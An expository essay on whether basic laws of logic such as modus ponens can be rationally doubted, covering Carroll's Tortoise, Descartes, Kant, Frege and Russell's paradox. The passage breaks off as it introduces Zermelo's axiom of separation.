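# Whether basic laws of logic can be rationally doubted when our logical concepts might be incoherent

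## What it would be to doubt a law of logic

Epistemologists, who study knowledge and justified belief, have long asked whether anyone could have good reason to doubt a basic law of logic. The question is peculiar because the doubter would have to reason about the law, and reasoning already relies on that law or on others like it. It has become harder since the end of the nineteenth century, as logicians have found concepts that seem perfectly clear but whose apparent rules lead to contradiction. This happened with the concept of a set, so it might conceivably have happened with the concept "if".

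Many philosophers deny that such a doubt could be serious. Some, following Immanuel Kant, hold that nothing counts as thinking unless it is subject to the basic laws of logic. Others hold that having the concept "if" entitles a person to reason with it in certain ways. The usual test case for both groups is modus ponens, the rule for inferring "q" from "p" and "if p then q". Paul Boghossian gives an everyday example in his half of *Blind Reasoning* (2003), whose other half is by Timothy Williamson. He believes that if today is the 20th, the pianist Martha Argerich is playing today in Carnegie Hall. He sees from the calendar that it is the 20th and concludes that she is playing there today.

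### The rule, the law and the belief

"Modus ponens" can mean a rule, a law or the content of a belief, and these are easily confused. A rule of inference is a pattern for moving from some beliefs to another, and it is neither true nor false. *Meaning and Justification* (Schechter and Enoch 2006) gives the rule in this form: from the beliefs p and if p then q, infer q. The law "if p, and if p then q, then q" is a statement, and it is true or false whether or not anybody reasons. The third meaning is the content of a thinker's belief that the rule is valid, meaning that it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion.

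Boghossian (2001), in *Knowledge of Logic*, distinguishes following modus ponens from believing that it is valid. A thinker reasons by modus ponens, roughly, if whenever she believes p and believes that if p then q, she is disposed either to believe q or to give up one of the other two beliefs. For example, someone who thinks that the shop is open, and that if it is open the lights are on, may sensibly give up the first belief when she sees a dark window. A small child has this disposition, but need not have any view about validity or even know what it is.

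Schechter and Enoch take modus ponens to be a plausible candidate for a basic rule, one that a thinker uses without deriving it from other rules. They admit that the rule people actually follow must be messier, since belief comes in degrees and nobody draws every trivial consequence of what she believes. But something close to modus ponens does seem basic. This makes doubting it awkward, because the doubter has no underlying rules to go back to, as she would with a derived rule.

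### Carroll's regress

The classic case for keeping the rule apart from the law is a three-page dialogue by Lewis Carroll, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, which appeared in the journal *Mind* in 1895. It drew no reply in Carroll's lifetime, as Abeles and Moktefi (2017), in an introduction also titled *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, point out, though philosophers of logic have since discussed it endlessly. Achilles and the Tortoise take a small piece of reasoning from Euclid:

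- (A) Things equal to the same thing are equal to one another.
- (B) Two sides of a certain triangle are both equal to the same thing.
- (Z) Those two sides are equal to one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but does not yet accept C, the hypothetical that if A and B are true, Z must be true. He challenges Achilles to use logic to force him to accept Z.

Achilles asks the Tortoise to grant C, and he does. Achilles now expects him to accept Z, since Z follows from A, B and C. The Tortoise replies that this is another hypothetical, D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Someone who failed to see that D is true could accept A, B and C without accepting Z. So Achilles asks him to grant D as well. The Tortoise grants it but still doesn't accept Z, and has Achilles write down E, that if A, B, C and D are true, Z must be true. When the narrator returns some months later, the notebook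 is nearly full. The Tortoise puts the count at a thousand and one steps, with several million to come.

Every hypothetical in the notebook is true, and the Tortoise accepts each one as soon as Achilles has written it down, but he never infers anything. Achilles added C to get him from A and B to Z. But C is only another premise, and the Tortoise still has to infer Z from the premises. The same goes for any further statement that the premises suffice. If we write p for "A and B" and q for "Z", then C is "if p then q", and D is "if p, and if p then q, then q", which is an instance of the law of modus ponens. The Tortoise therefore accepts the law, at least in this case, and still does not follow the rule.

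Achilles arguably goes wrong early on, when he agrees that a reader who accepts A and B but not C is under no logical necessity to accept Z. If Z follows from A and B, it follows whether or not the reader has noticed. *Skeptics and Unruly Connectives* (Oxton 2018) quotes Bertrand Russell on a related point, that "therefore" is a different notion from "implies". Someone who says "p, therefore q" asserts p, while someone who says that p implies q only considers it.

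The same regress threatens the view that reasoning by modus ponens consists in believing something about modus ponens. Besson (2019), in *Knowledge of Logical Generality and the Possibility of Deductive Reasoning*, illustrates this with a thinker who believes that it is day, and that if it is day it is light. If she also needed to believe that these two entail "it is light", that belief would join her premises, and she would need another belief to get from the larger set to the conclusion. Boghossian presses a variant in *Blind Reasoning*. Even if a thinker knows that every inference of the modus ponens form is valid, to apply this knowledge to the Carnegie Hall case she must reason that this inference has that form and is therefore valid. In Boghossian's view, that reasoning itself uses modus ponens, and he concludes that some inference must be "blind but blameless". Besson objects that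 ordinary reasoners need not apply a general principle to a particular case, so the circularity does not arise. On either view, the thinker can infer "it is light" from her two beliefs without first consulting a theory of why she may.

None of this is a reason to doubt modus ponens. The Tortoise gives no grounds for refusing the inference, and rational doubt requires reasons that the doubter can assess.

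### Four doubts

Oxton contrasts the Tortoise with a more troublesome sceptic, who denies the hypothetical outright. But a sceptic who objects to modus ponens could mean any of four things.

She might suspect that the law is false, so that for some choice of p and q the statement "if p, and if p then q, then q" fails. Or she might suspect that the rule is invalid and sometimes leads from truths to a falsehood. In ordinary logic these doubts are equivalent, but in some systems a person can accept the law and reject the rule. One is Graham Priest's "logic of paradox" (1979), in which some sentences can be both true and false, and "if p then q" amounts to "not p, or q". Let p be both true and false, and let q be simply false. Then p is true, and "if p then q" is true because "not p" is true, but q is not true, so the rule fails. The law is still true, as it always is in this system, although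 here it is also false.

There are less exotic grounds for doubting modus ponens. Ten thousand grains of sand make a heap. If ten thousand do, then 9,999 do, and so on down. Someone who accepts all the conditionals and applies modus ponens 9,999 times will conclude that one grain makes a heap. Most people would rather reject one of the premises, but Boghossian mentions in passing that philosophers debate whether to restrict modus ponens in such cases. Even if restricting it is a mistake, the paradox gives them a reason to doubt it.

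A sceptic might also grant that modus ponens is valid but doubt that anyone is justified in using it. *Blind Reasoning* gives an example of a valid rule that someone could use without justification. The rule goes from "x, y, z and n are positive whole numbers and n is greater than 2" straight to "xⁿ + yⁿ is not equal to zⁿ". Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's last theorem established that this rule never leads from truth to falsehood, but a person who had never heard of the theorem and simply reasoned that way would not be justified. Schechter and Enoch think that philosophers owe an explanation of what modus ponens has that the Fermat rule lacks, even if ordinary reasoners can do without one. Michael Dummett, whom Boghossian quotes, distinguished the person who really doubts a law and needs persuading from the philosopher who accepts it and is puzzled about her right to it. Only the person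 who really doubts the law would stop using modus ponens if no explanation were found.

### Doubting the concept "if"

The remaining doubt is that something is wrong with the concept "if" itself. To possess a concept is to be able to have thoughts that contain it. A girl who can wonder whether her uncle is a bachelor possesses the concept *bachelor*. Many philosophers think that some concepts have constitutive rules, which a thinker must accept, or be disposed to follow, to possess the concept. For example, someone with no inclination to infer "it is cold" from "it is cold and it is wet" would not seem to have the concept "and". Modus ponens similarly seems to be a constitutive rule for "if". Boghossian insists that possessing "if" could require making this inference, but not believing that it is valid, since many people who think with "if" have never thought about validity.

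A concept is incoherent when the rules built into it together lead to contradiction or allow any conclusion to be derived. Two apparent examples are "tonk", a connective that Arthur Prior invented in 1960, and the naive concept of a set, on which every condition determines a set. Their rules seem to be built into them just as modus ponens is built into "if", so being built into a concept may not be enough to make a rule trustworthy.

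Suspecting that "if" is incoherent is different from believing that the law of modus ponens is false. Schechter and Enoch discuss a milder case, Dummett's example of "boche", an old term of abuse for Germans. Its rules go from "x is German" to "x is boche", and from "x is boche" to "x is cruel". The concept is not incoherent, since its rules do not contradict each other, but it is defective in that having it does not entitle anyone to follow those rules. A decent person rejects the concept by no longer using the word. She does not claim that Hans is not boche, or that some boches are kind, because those sentences use the same bad concept.

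The person who doubts "if" is in much the same position. The negation of the law, "it is not the case that if p, and if p then q, then q", also contains "if", so any defect in that concept affects both. Perhaps an incoherent concept is not a real concept, in which case neither sentence expresses a thought that could be true or false. Or perhaps it is a real concept whose rules allow one to derive both the law and its negation. Either way, she has no more reason to believe the negation than the law, so she suspends judgement about both. Showing that it would be absurd to deny the law therefore does not answer her doubt.

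There is one obvious disanalogy. Anybody can do without "boche", and it is far from clear that anybody can do without "if".

### What one cannot help accepting

If nobody can stop accepting modus ponens, that is a fact about human psychology. Whether anyone is rationally required to accept it is a question about reasons, and either can be true without the other. Near the end of Carroll's dialogue, Achilles confuses the two when he says that the Tortoise *must* now accept Z and also that the Tortoise *can't help himself*. The Tortoise plainly can help himself. If A and B give him conclusive reason to believe Z, he is rationally required to believe it, but he has no trouble ignoring that requirement. Conversely, a man with a morbid fear of flying may be unable to stop believing that his plane will crash, although all his evidence is against it.

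The fact that people try to doubt a logical principle and fail does not show that it is immune to rational doubt. A defender of logic will say that modus ponens is nothing like a phobia, because it strikes people as self-evident when they consider it calmly. But Euclid's parallel postulate also seemed self-evident for a very long time, and Boghossian knows of no criterion that separates what is self-evident from what merely seems so. *Making Exceptions* (2021) says that people feel completely justified when they contemplate basic logical principles, but it concedes that such impressions are fallible, since a few principles that looked evident have led to paradox. *Logic and the Laws of Thought* therefore makes a strong claim when it says that some logical principles are immune to rational doubt.

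Even the psychological claim is complicated, because a person may only be unable to stop following the rule, which is different from believing that it is valid. She might keep inferring by modus ponens while keeping an open mind about its validity or, if belief comes in degrees, while being slightly less than certain of it. Much of the disagreement between the two sides is about whether that state is reasonable.

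### Sheffer's predicament

Anyone who hopes to settle these doubts by argument faces what the logician Harry Sheffer called the "logocentric" predicament. In a 1926 review of the second edition of *Principia Mathematica*, Sheffer wrote that to give an account of logic, one must "presuppose and employ logic" (quoted in Hanna 2022, *The Fully Generalized and Strengthened Logocentric Predicament*). McNulty (2023), in *German Idealism and the Logocentric Predicament*, traces the problem back to Aristotle and compares it to the early modern worry that nobody can get outside her own perceptions to check them against the world. McNulty presents it as a dilemma. Either the basic laws are a brute fact for which no one can give a reason, or there is an argument for them, which will have to use them. Such an argument looks circular. Appealing to brute fact looks complacent as long as some people dissent,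 as do philosophers who think that the liar sentence, which says of itself that it is false, is a true contradiction.

Some kinds of circularity are worse than others. An argument that includes its own conclusion among its premises proves nothing, since one could prove anything that way. A rule-circular argument uses the rule it defends in one of its steps, but doesn't assume the rule's validity as a premise. Boghossian gives an example for modus ponens. Suppose that p and "if p then q" are both true. By the truth table for "if", if both are true, then q is true. So q is true. The last step uses modus ponens. Boghossian thinks such an argument can still justify belief in the rule's validity under certain conditions, but he grants that it will not persuade anyone who really doubts the rule, because she will not accept the last step.

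Appealing to experience instead of pure argument does not help much. W. V. Quine held that experience supports logic in the way it supports physics. In his view, we compare packages, each combining a scientific theory with a logic, and keep the one that best fits what people observe. But comparing packages takes reasoning, such as "Whichever package predicts the observations is better; this package predicts them; so this package is better." Boghossian allows that one might settle disputes about outlying parts of logic this way, such as whether quantum mechanics counts against the distributive laws, but the core principles must already be in use to make the comparison.

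Hanna uses the predicament to argue that the sceptic about logic refutes herself, because she needs arguments to support her scepticism and every argument uses logic. This objection looks strongest against someone who claims to have established that logic is unjustifiable. It has less force against someone who reasons by the rules she has, finds that they lead to a contradiction, and concludes that at least one of them must be faulty. Using those rules need not commit her to them, just as reducing an opponent's view to absurdity does not commit anyone to the opponent's premises.

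## Descartes, Kant and Frege on laws we cannot think without (1641–1893)

René Descartes carefully described what happens when someone finds a belief irresistible and still suspects it, though he never singled out modus ponens for doubt. He begins with the worry, in the First Meditation, that an all-powerful God may have made him so that he goes wrong every time he adds two and three. Scribano's *Divine Deception in Descartes' Meditations* connects this worry with Descartes's unusual view that God freely created the eternal truths. In a letter of 1644, Descartes applied that view even to the principle that contradictories cannot be true together, which he thought God was not compelled to make true.

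### Irresistible while one attends

In the Third Meditation of his *Meditations* (1641), Descartes alternates between two states of mind. He admits, when he thinks about God's power, that God could easily make him mistaken even about what seems most evident. But when he considers a particular truth, such as that two and three make five, he is so convinced that he defies any deceiver to make it false. He has no grounds for believing in a deceitful God and does not yet know whether God exists, so he calls his reason for doubt "very slight, and, so to speak, metaphysical". Still, he thinks he cannot be certain of anything else until he has removed it.

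A reasonable person can be in both states because the doubt is indirect. While Descartes attends to the sum, he cannot doubt it. Later he can think of it as one of the things he finds most evident, and wonder whether all such things are true. An accountant may similarly be sure of each entry in a ledger as she checks it, and later suspect that the ledger contains a mistake. In the Fifth Meditation, Descartes says he cannot help believing that the angles of a triangle equal two right angles while he attends to the proof. Once he stops, he may come to doubt the theorem if he does not know that there is a God, even though he remembers having understood the proof. Someone could doubt modus ponens in the same way. She could find the inference about Argerich's concert irresistible as she makes it, and later wonder whether the inferences she finds irresistible are valid.

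Descartes distinguishes a "spontaneous inclination" to believe something, which has often led him astray, from what the "natural light" of reason shows him. He says that what the natural light shows him can in no way be doubtful, because he has no other faculty that he could trust as much and that could show him otherwise. If he is right, nothing will ever correct the natural light, but it does not follow that the natural light is free of error.

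Descartes makes a mistake similar to Achilles's confusion of "must" with "can't help". In *Truth and Stability in Descartes's Meditations*, Jonathan Bennett points out that Descartes shifts between the idea of being unable to doubt something and the idea of being obliged not to. For example, when Descartes resolves to reject everything in which he "could imagine the least doubt", he might mean everything he could bring himself to be less than sure of, or everything he could see a reason to doubt, and Bennett finds no decisive way to choose between these readings.

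### The circle, and the angel

Descartes tries to remove his metaphysical doubt by proving that God exists and is no deceiver. He has an idea of an infinite being. He argues that a cause must contain at least as much reality as its effect, and that the cause of an idea must contain at least as much reality as the idea represents. Because he is finite, he cannot be the source of this idea, so an infinite being must exist. Since deceit is a defect, this being does not deceive, and Descartes concludes that whatever he perceives clearly and distinctly is true.

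But Descartes accepts the principle about causes because he perceives it clearly. In the Fourth Objections, the theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that we are sure God exists only because we clearly perceive it, so we must already be sure that what we clearly perceive is true. Descartes replied that he needs God to vouch only for what he remembers having perceived clearly, not for what he is perceiving now. On this account, he can go through the whole proof while he cannot doubt any of its steps, and afterwards use the result to justify trusting what he remembers having perceived clearly.

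But Descartes had doubted more than his memory. In the triangle passage he says he can persuade himself that nature made him liable to error even about what he apprehends most evidently. That doubt concerns the perceiving itself, and it applies to the proof of God as much as to the proof about triangles. At most, he can say that the proof of God gives him a reply when the doubt returns. He makes this point about an atheist who studies geometry, a case that Marin Mersenne and others had raised in the Second Objections. In *Objections to Descartes's Meditations, and his Replies*, Descartes grants that the atheist clearly perceives the theorem about the triangle, but says he lacks true knowledge of it because a doubt might occur to him that he could not answer.

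Descartes gives a bolder answer in the same set of replies. He imagines someone saying that what we are so firmly persuaded of appears false to God or to an angel, and is therefore false absolutely speaking. He asks why this should matter to us when we neither believe in this absolute falsity nor even suspect it. He has in mind a conviction so firm that we could never have any reason to doubt it, and he thinks nobody could reasonably want more.

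Descartes may seem here to have given up on truth and settled for beliefs that nothing will dislodge. On a milder reading, he is saying that the mere possibility of an angel who disagrees is no reason to doubt anything, since the angel hasn't told us what is wrong with our proof. That seems a fair answer to the angel. But he still has to show that we could never have reason to doubt our most evident beliefs, and our inability to resist them while we attend to them does not show this.

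### Kant's two logics

Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz denied that God chose the eternal truths. He located them in God's understanding, which does not depend on God's will. He also thought that general principles are as necessary for thought as muscles and tendons are for walking, even if we never think about them. Tolley (2006), in *Kant on the Nature of Logical Laws*, argues that Kant took over much of this picture. This picture suggests a different defence of logic, based on what thinking is instead of who made the thinker.

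In *The Critique of Pure Reason* (1781, with a second edition in 1787), Kant traces knowledge to sensibility, through which we receive impressions of things, and the understanding, through which we think about them. General logic contains the rules we need whatever we are thinking about, and Kant says that without them we could not use the understanding at all. In its pure form, general logic sets aside psychology, including memory, habit and prejudice, and leaves the causes of error to what he calls applied logic. A set of beliefs can follow all the rules of general logic and still be false. If all metals conduct electricity and copper is a metal, we can use general logic to infer that copper conducts electricity, but not to find out whether copper is a metal.

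Transcendental logic, Kant's own invention, takes account of objects, unlike general logic. It concerns how we can know anything about objects independently of experience, and what justifies us in applying to them certain very general concepts, the categories, such as cause and substance. "Some events have no cause" is not a contradiction, so general logic does not rule it out. Kant rejects it because he thinks we could not experience a world of objects at all unless its events had causes.

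In a footnote to the second edition of the *Critique of Pure Reason* (Bxxvi), Kant distinguishes thinking from knowing. He says that to know an object, I must be able to prove that it is possible, whereas "I can think whatever I like" provided that the thought contains no contradiction. This allows him to think about God and the soul while denying that anyone has knowledge of them. It also appears to imply that we cannot think contradictions.

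Kant considers, near the end of his defence of the categories (B167–168), the suggestion that our creator planted the concept of cause in us and arranged for nature to agree with it. He replies that I could not then say that an effect is necessarily connected with its cause. I could say only that I am so made that I cannot think of them otherwise, which is "just what the sceptic wants". I also could not argue with someone who said he felt no such compulsion. The criticism also applies to Descartes, who relied on a benevolent creator to match the mind to the world.

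Kant thought he could give a better defence of the category of cause. He argued that it helps to make experience possible, so every object we can experience must conform to it. He cannot simply repeat this argument for general logic, which by definition abstracts from our relation to objects, and he offers no separate proof that its laws are true. If a defender of modus ponens can say only "I cannot think otherwise", Kant's complaint at B167–168 seems to apply to her as well.

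### Breaking the laws of thought

Perhaps she can add that nobody at all could think otherwise, because anything that broke the laws of logic would not be thinking. Scholars disagree about whether Kant believed this. In a handbook that Benjamin Jäsche compiled at Kant's request in 1800, logic concerns how we ought to think, not how we do. Most readers have therefore taken Kant's logical laws to be norms. Tolley thinks they are mistaken. On his account, a law is a norm for someone only if they can break it and, when they do, are still the same kind of being and still bound by it. Traffic law is a norm for drivers, since a speeding driver is still a driver. The moral law is a norm for human beings but not, Kant says, for a perfectly holy will, which cannot act wrongly. The moral law describes how such a will acts.

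Tolley argues that the understanding stands to logic as the holy will stands to morality. Kant says that the understanding cannot depart from its own laws by itself, and in a 1790 polemic against Johann August Eberhard he says that whatever conflicts with the principle of contradiction is "not even a thought". On this reading, the laws of logic are conditions on thinking at all, unlike the rules a person must follow to have some particular concept. The "ought" in Jäsche's handbook comes from outside these laws, because people need to think to reach truth and the other things they care about.

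In *The Normativity of Kant's Logical Laws*, Leech (2017) proposes a compromise. She argues that the laws of logic are constitutive norms of thought, standards that an activity must be answerable to if it is to count as thinking, even when it falls short of them. She compares them to the rules of football. A player who punches the ball towards the goal is still playing football, because the punch counts as a foul. If it counted as neither right nor wrong, he would be playing something else. The rules for sonnets, by contrast, decide what counts as a sonnet, so a poem of twelve lines is not a sonnet at all. Leech claims that this distinction best fits what Kant wrote, but not that he drew it himself.

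Much of Leech's case concerns contradictions. In the Antinomies of the *Critique*, Kant presents apparently good arguments both that the world is finite and that it is infinite, and traces the conflict to an assumption that both sides share. As Leech points out, a reader can follow this only if she can think that the world is both finite and infinite, see that this is a contradiction, and reject the assumption that leads to it. Kant also believed, against everyone before him, that "7 + 5 = 12" is not true merely by virtue of its concepts, so that denying it is not a contradiction. If contradictions were unthinkable, he could have proved this quickly by asking his readers to think that 7 + 5 is not 12 and to notice that they had succeeded, but he never does so.

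The remark against Eberhard is harder for Leech to explain. She notes that on the page before it, Kant allows that someone can affirm the contradictory judgement "some bodies are simple" in order to see what follows from it. So she treats "not even a thought" as a polemical overstatement. She takes the footnote at Bxxvi to mean that a contradictory thought cannot be true of anything, not that it cannot exist. That is a strained reading of "I can think whatever I like". Tolley can explain these two passages more easily than Leech can, though she can explain the Antinomies more easily.

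People's actual mistakes are a better test of the two views than Kant's wording. Suppose a man believes that if it has rained, the street is wet. He sees that the street is wet and concludes that it has rained. On Tolley's reading he has made no inference at all, though we would naturally say he has made a bad one. Association led him from one thought to another, and he mistook this for an inference. Kant calls this "logical illusion", the mere imitation of the form of reason. The man's judgement that he has inferred something is false but not illogical, so he can be wrong about his own thinking without having had an illogical thought.

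Then a neighbour mentions that the street cleaners have just been round, and the man withdraws his conclusion. In her earlier paper, *Logic and the Laws of Thought*, Leech objects that the strict view cannot make sense of such corrections. The man seems to reason badly at first and then correct his reasoning. If the first step was not thinking, the laws of thought did not apply to it, and it is unclear how a logical consideration could correct it. Tolley might answer that the man merely changes his mind about what he did. He no longer thinks he inferred that it has rained, so he no longer has a reason to believe it.

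That reply works fairly well for the wet street, but less well when the mistake is a contradiction. Suppose a student assumes that there is a largest prime number, and gives up the assumption because she derives from it that some number both is and is not prime. She seems to need the contradictory thought in order to reject it. If she has only an imitation of a thought, Leech argues in *Logic and the Laws of Thought*, she may lose it through some psychological cause, but she has no logical means of rejecting it. Leech's own view handles the case easily, because it holds that the student had a thought that was answerable to logic and failed to meet its standards.

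Leech has difficulty saying how badly someone can reason and still be thinking. Thinkers need not know any logic, she says, but they should be sensitive to logical correction. This accounts for the man in the wet street. It is less clear how it applies to someone who has studied a law, rejects it, and gives reasons for refusing correction. Such a person isn't obviously insensitive to logic and may be more sensitive to it than most people.

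Leech argues that some principles are beyond rational doubt, and explains this with the idea of a constitutive norm. But even the stricter view, that nobody can break the laws of thought, leaves some room for doubt, since Tolley allows that people can be wrong about which laws these are. Kant himself, in an essay of 1762, accused traditional logicians of false subtlety. They recognised four figures of the syllogism, and he argued that three of them yield a valid inference only with the help of a further, unspoken step. So someone who is certain of the stricter view may still reasonably ask whether a given rule is a law of thought.

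### Frege's logical aliens

By the late nineteenth century many logicians treated the laws of logic as laws of human psychology. Gottlob Frege replied that being true is different from being taken as true, and that something could be true even if everyone took it to be false. He held that the laws of logic are laws of truth, "boundary stones set in an eternal foundation", which our thought can overflow but not move. His main attack is in the preface to *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik* (1893), the book in which he tried to derive arithmetic from logic. Its chief target was Benno Erdmann, who thought the laws of logic might hold only for thinking like ours.

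For Frege, the laws of logic are laws of truth, which describe how things are and prescribe only indirectly. Anyone who wants to judge truly ought to judge in accordance with such laws, and he thinks this is as true of the laws of geometry and physics as of those of logic. The laws of logic have a better claim to be called laws of thought only because they are the most general laws, prescribing how one ought to think on any subject, "if one is to think at all".

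Frege then asks what we should say if we met beings whose laws of thought flatly contradicted ours, and who therefore often reached opposite results in practice. The psychological logician could say only that those laws hold for them and these hold for us. Frege would say that we had found a previously unknown type of madness. Suppose we conclude from some measurements that a bridge will bear a train, and they conclude from the same measurements that it will not. The psychological logician has to treat this as a difference between two species, with neither mistaken. But the bridge will either hold or collapse, so one of the two conclusions is false.

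Bruno, in *Logical and Moral Aliens within Us*, takes the remark about madness to mean that such beings are unintelligible, because a total violation of the laws, unlike an occasional mistake, would not be thinking at all. The phrase "if one is to think at all" gives him some support. But Frege goes on to say that we can suppose there are beings who reject a law we cannot reject, though we cannot suppose that they are right. To call them mad is to say that they judge wrongly, which suggests that they do judge.

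Frege rejects psychology as an account of what makes the laws of logic true, then asks why, and with what right, we acknowledge them. Within logic, he says, we can justify a law only by deriving it from another, so a law that cannot be derived this way has no logical justification. Outside logic, someone might argue that our nature and circumstances force us to make judgements, and that we cannot do so without acknowledging, for example, that everything is identical with itself, unless we are willing to confuse our thought and eventually give up judging altogether. Frege neither disputes nor supports this argument, but observes that it gives a reason for our taking the law to be true, not a reason for its being true.

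This is close to Kant's complaint at B167–168, but here the subject is logic itself, and Frege offers nothing better. He says that he, at least, cannot doubt whether he or the aliens are right. People who acknowledge and doubt a law in the same breath seem to him to be trying to jump out of their own skins, and he can only warn them against it. The warning is reasonable, but it applies only to doubting a law while acknowledging it. Descartes could not do that either. He turned his attention away and doubted later, and Frege has no argument against that. In the same preface, Frege says which of his own laws he expects people to dispute, although he held that law to be purely logical.

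### From "inescapable" to "true"

Even if nobody can think without accepting the law of modus ponens, it does not follow that the law is true. Making plans may require a person to assume that she will be alive next week, but assuming this does not make it true. Nor does the law's truth follow from the weaker claim that all thinking is subject to it. Everyone who plays football is subject to the rule against handling the ball, and that rule is neither true nor false. Nobody can opt out of logic as they can out of football, but pointing this out only repeats the claim that logic is inescapable.

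Even if Tolley is right about what thought is, and nobody can think that a law of logic is false, a doubter can still worry that the law is defective in some other way. Someone who suspects that the concept "if" is incoherent suspends judgement about both the law and its negation, so being unable to think the negation would not reassure her.

If two equally inescapable principles contradicted each other, at least one inescapable principle would not be true. Kant came closest to considering this problem, in the Antinomies. He blamed the conflict on the assumption that we know things as they are in themselves, not on logic.

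## Naive set theory and Russell's contradiction (from 1893)

Basic Law V was the law Frege expected people to dispute. He used it to treat numbers as objects and took it to be part of logic, but it leads to a contradiction.

### From Basic Law V to naive comprehension

The law concerns what Frege called concepts. He did not mean ingredients of anyone's thoughts. He meant functions that assign each object either truth or falsity, and we can think of them as conditions that an object either meets or does not meet. The extension of a condition F, written {x : F(x)}, is the collection of things that meet F, taken as a single object. Basic Law V is then:

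{x : F(x)} = {x : G(x)} ↔ ∀x(F(x) ↔ G(x))

In words, two conditions have the same extension if and only if exactly the same things meet them. In Euclidean geometry, for example, "equilateral triangle" and "equiangular triangle" are different conditions with the same extension. Frege stated the law for functions of every kind. He assigned each function an object called its value-range, which Green, Rossberg and Ebert (2015) compare to what we now call the function's graph.

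Naive comprehension is the principle that every condition determines a set of exactly the things that satisfy it:

∃y∀x(x ∈ y ↔ φ(x))

Here "∈" means "is a member of", and φ is any condition that does not mention y. Frege did not adopt this as an axiom, but it follows from Basic Law V. Bremer, in *Frege's Basic Law (V) and Cantor's Theorem*, begins by putting F in place of G. The right-hand side becomes the claim that a thing meets F if and only if it meets F. That is a logical truth, so the left-hand side, {x : F(x)} = {x : F(x)}, is also true, and so something is the extension of F. Since F could be any condition, every condition has an extension.

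It remains to show that the members of this extension are exactly the things that meet F. Frege defined membership roughly as follows. A thing a is a member of y if and only if y is the extension of some condition that a meets. So if a meets F, a is a member of F's extension. Conversely, suppose that a is a member of F's extension. Then a meets some condition G with the same extension as F. By Basic Law V, conditions with the same extension are met by the same things, so a meets F. This step uses only that direction of the law, which Frege labelled Vb.

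### The contradiction, line by line

Most sets are not members of themselves. For instance, the set of men is not a man. Russell's contradiction comes from applying comprehension to the condition "x is not a member of x".

1. ∃y∀x(x ∈ y ↔ x ∉ x). This is naive comprehension, with "x ∉ x" as the condition.
2. ∀x(x ∈ r ↔ x ∉ x). Existential instantiation: there is such a set, so we name one r.
3. r ∈ r ↔ r ∉ r. Universal instantiation: what holds of everything holds of r.
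4. r ∈ r or r ∉ r. Excluded middle.
5. Suppose r ∈ r. Then r ∉ r, by line 3 and modus ponens. So r ∈ r and r ∉ r, by conjunction introduction.
6. Suppose r ∉ r. Then r ∈ r, by line 3 and modus ponens. So again r ∈ r and r ∉ r, by conjunction introduction.
7. r ∈ r and r ∉ r. Proof by cases, from lines 4, 5 and 6.

In classical logic, we can then derive any sentence P. From "r ∈ r" we infer "r ∈ r or P" by disjunction introduction. Since we also have r ∉ r, P follows by disjunctive syllogism. If comprehension is a constitutive rule for "set", then the concept of a set is incoherent.

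The argument does not need excluded middle. Line 5 shows that "r ∈ r" leads to a contradiction, so we can conclude by reductio that r ∉ r, and then use line 3 to get r ∈ r. Frege's own derivation is similar. Modus ponens is harder to avoid, since both versions use it. Someone who was certain of comprehension would therefore have some reason to examine modus ponens closely.

### Russell's letter and Frege's appendix

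In *BR to Gottlob Frege, 16 June 1902*, Russell (1902) told Frege that he agreed with him in all essentials, including his rejection of psychology in logic, but had found one difficulty. He first stated it for predicates. Let w be the predicate that applies to exactly those predicates that do not apply to themselves. If w applies to itself, then it does not, and if it does not, then it does. Russell concluded that w is not a predicate and that, likewise, no class contains exactly the classes that do not belong to themselves. A postscript gives the class version in Peano's notation.

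The second volume of Frege's *Grundgesetze* was already in press, and he added an appendix, which appeared in 1903 and is included in *Translations from the Writings of Gottlob Frege*. In it he considers whether excluded middle might fail for classes. He thinks classes would then not be objects in the full sense, and he would need separate rules for functions that apply to proper objects, to improper ones, or to both. When he also sorts functions by their kind of value, he gets nine types, and then further types without end. He also considers treating names of classes as parts of longer signs, with no reference of their own. But then "2" would not name anything, and arithmetic would lose its generality. He concludes that the mistake must lie in Vb.

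Frege then proves a more general result that does not depend on extensions. However we assign an object to each condition, there will be two conditions that get the same object, and that object will meet one of them but not the other. For example, if we assign each condition the number of things that meet it, "is the number 1" and "is the Moon" both get the number 1, which meets only the first. So Vb fails whatever extensions are.

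Suppose there were only three objects. There are eight ways to pick out some, all or none of them, so there are eight conditions that differ in which objects meet them. Basic Law V requires these conditions to have eight different extensions, but extensions are themselves objects, and there are only three. Georg Cantor, who founded set theory, had proved that the same shortage arises even if there are infinitely many objects. Russell told Frege in a second letter that he had found his contradiction by studying Cantor's proof. According to Bremer, Frege replied in August 1902 that he doubted the proof that conditions outnumber objects, because a one-to-one correspondence presupposes identity and only objects can be identical. Bremer shows that one can define the correspondence without talking of identical conditions.

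Frege tried to repair the law by disregarding the extensions themselves when checking whether the same things meet two conditions. Bremer notes that the repaired law allows at most a couple of objects, too few to serve as a basis for arithmetic.

### Irresistible, or only natural?

In the appendix, Frege admits he had always known that Basic Law V lacked the self-evidence of his other axioms, which a logical law should have. He would gladly have done without it, but knew of no substitute. His doubt was not just hindsight, since he had pointed to the weak spot in 1893, and nobody expresses the same doubt about modus ponens.

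Others have found the law much more obvious. Weber (2021), in *Paradoxes; or, "Here in the Presence of an Absurdity"*, calls it obvious to the point of banality. He quotes Ernst Zermelo, who first axiomatized set theory in 1908, as saying that the principles behind the contradictions seemed necessarily to govern our thinking. He also reports that several leading mathematicians, including Henri Poincaré, refused to consider restricting comprehension. But the logician George Boolos wrote only that naive set theory was "initially quite credible" and might occur to someone quite naturally.

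Comprehension seems to have been natural but not irresistible. Cantor believed from about 1890 that some collections are too large to be sets, though he did not publish this, and Russell gave up comprehension in the same letter that announced the contradiction. So the case is useful as an example of a rule that seemed to be part of a concept, but it does not show that a principle nobody can help accepting may turn out to be false.

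A mathematics teacher in 1900 might have told her students that every condition determines a set, and that anyone who denied this had not understood the word "set". There are three main views of what she would have got wrong.

### An incoherent concept, since replaced

Perhaps she was right about what "set" meant. On this view, comprehension was a constitutive rule, the concept was incoherent, and mathematicians replaced it with a better one. The best argument for this is the way Zermelo chose his axioms. Tapia Navarro (2026) recounts in *En defensa de la concepción ingenua de "conjunto"* that Zermelo wanted to restrict the old principles enough to exclude the contradictions while keeping everything valuable in the theory. He left aside where his axioms came from and how far they were valid. He seems to have been designing a substitute rather than analysing a concept he already had.

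His substitute for comprehension is the axiom of separation:

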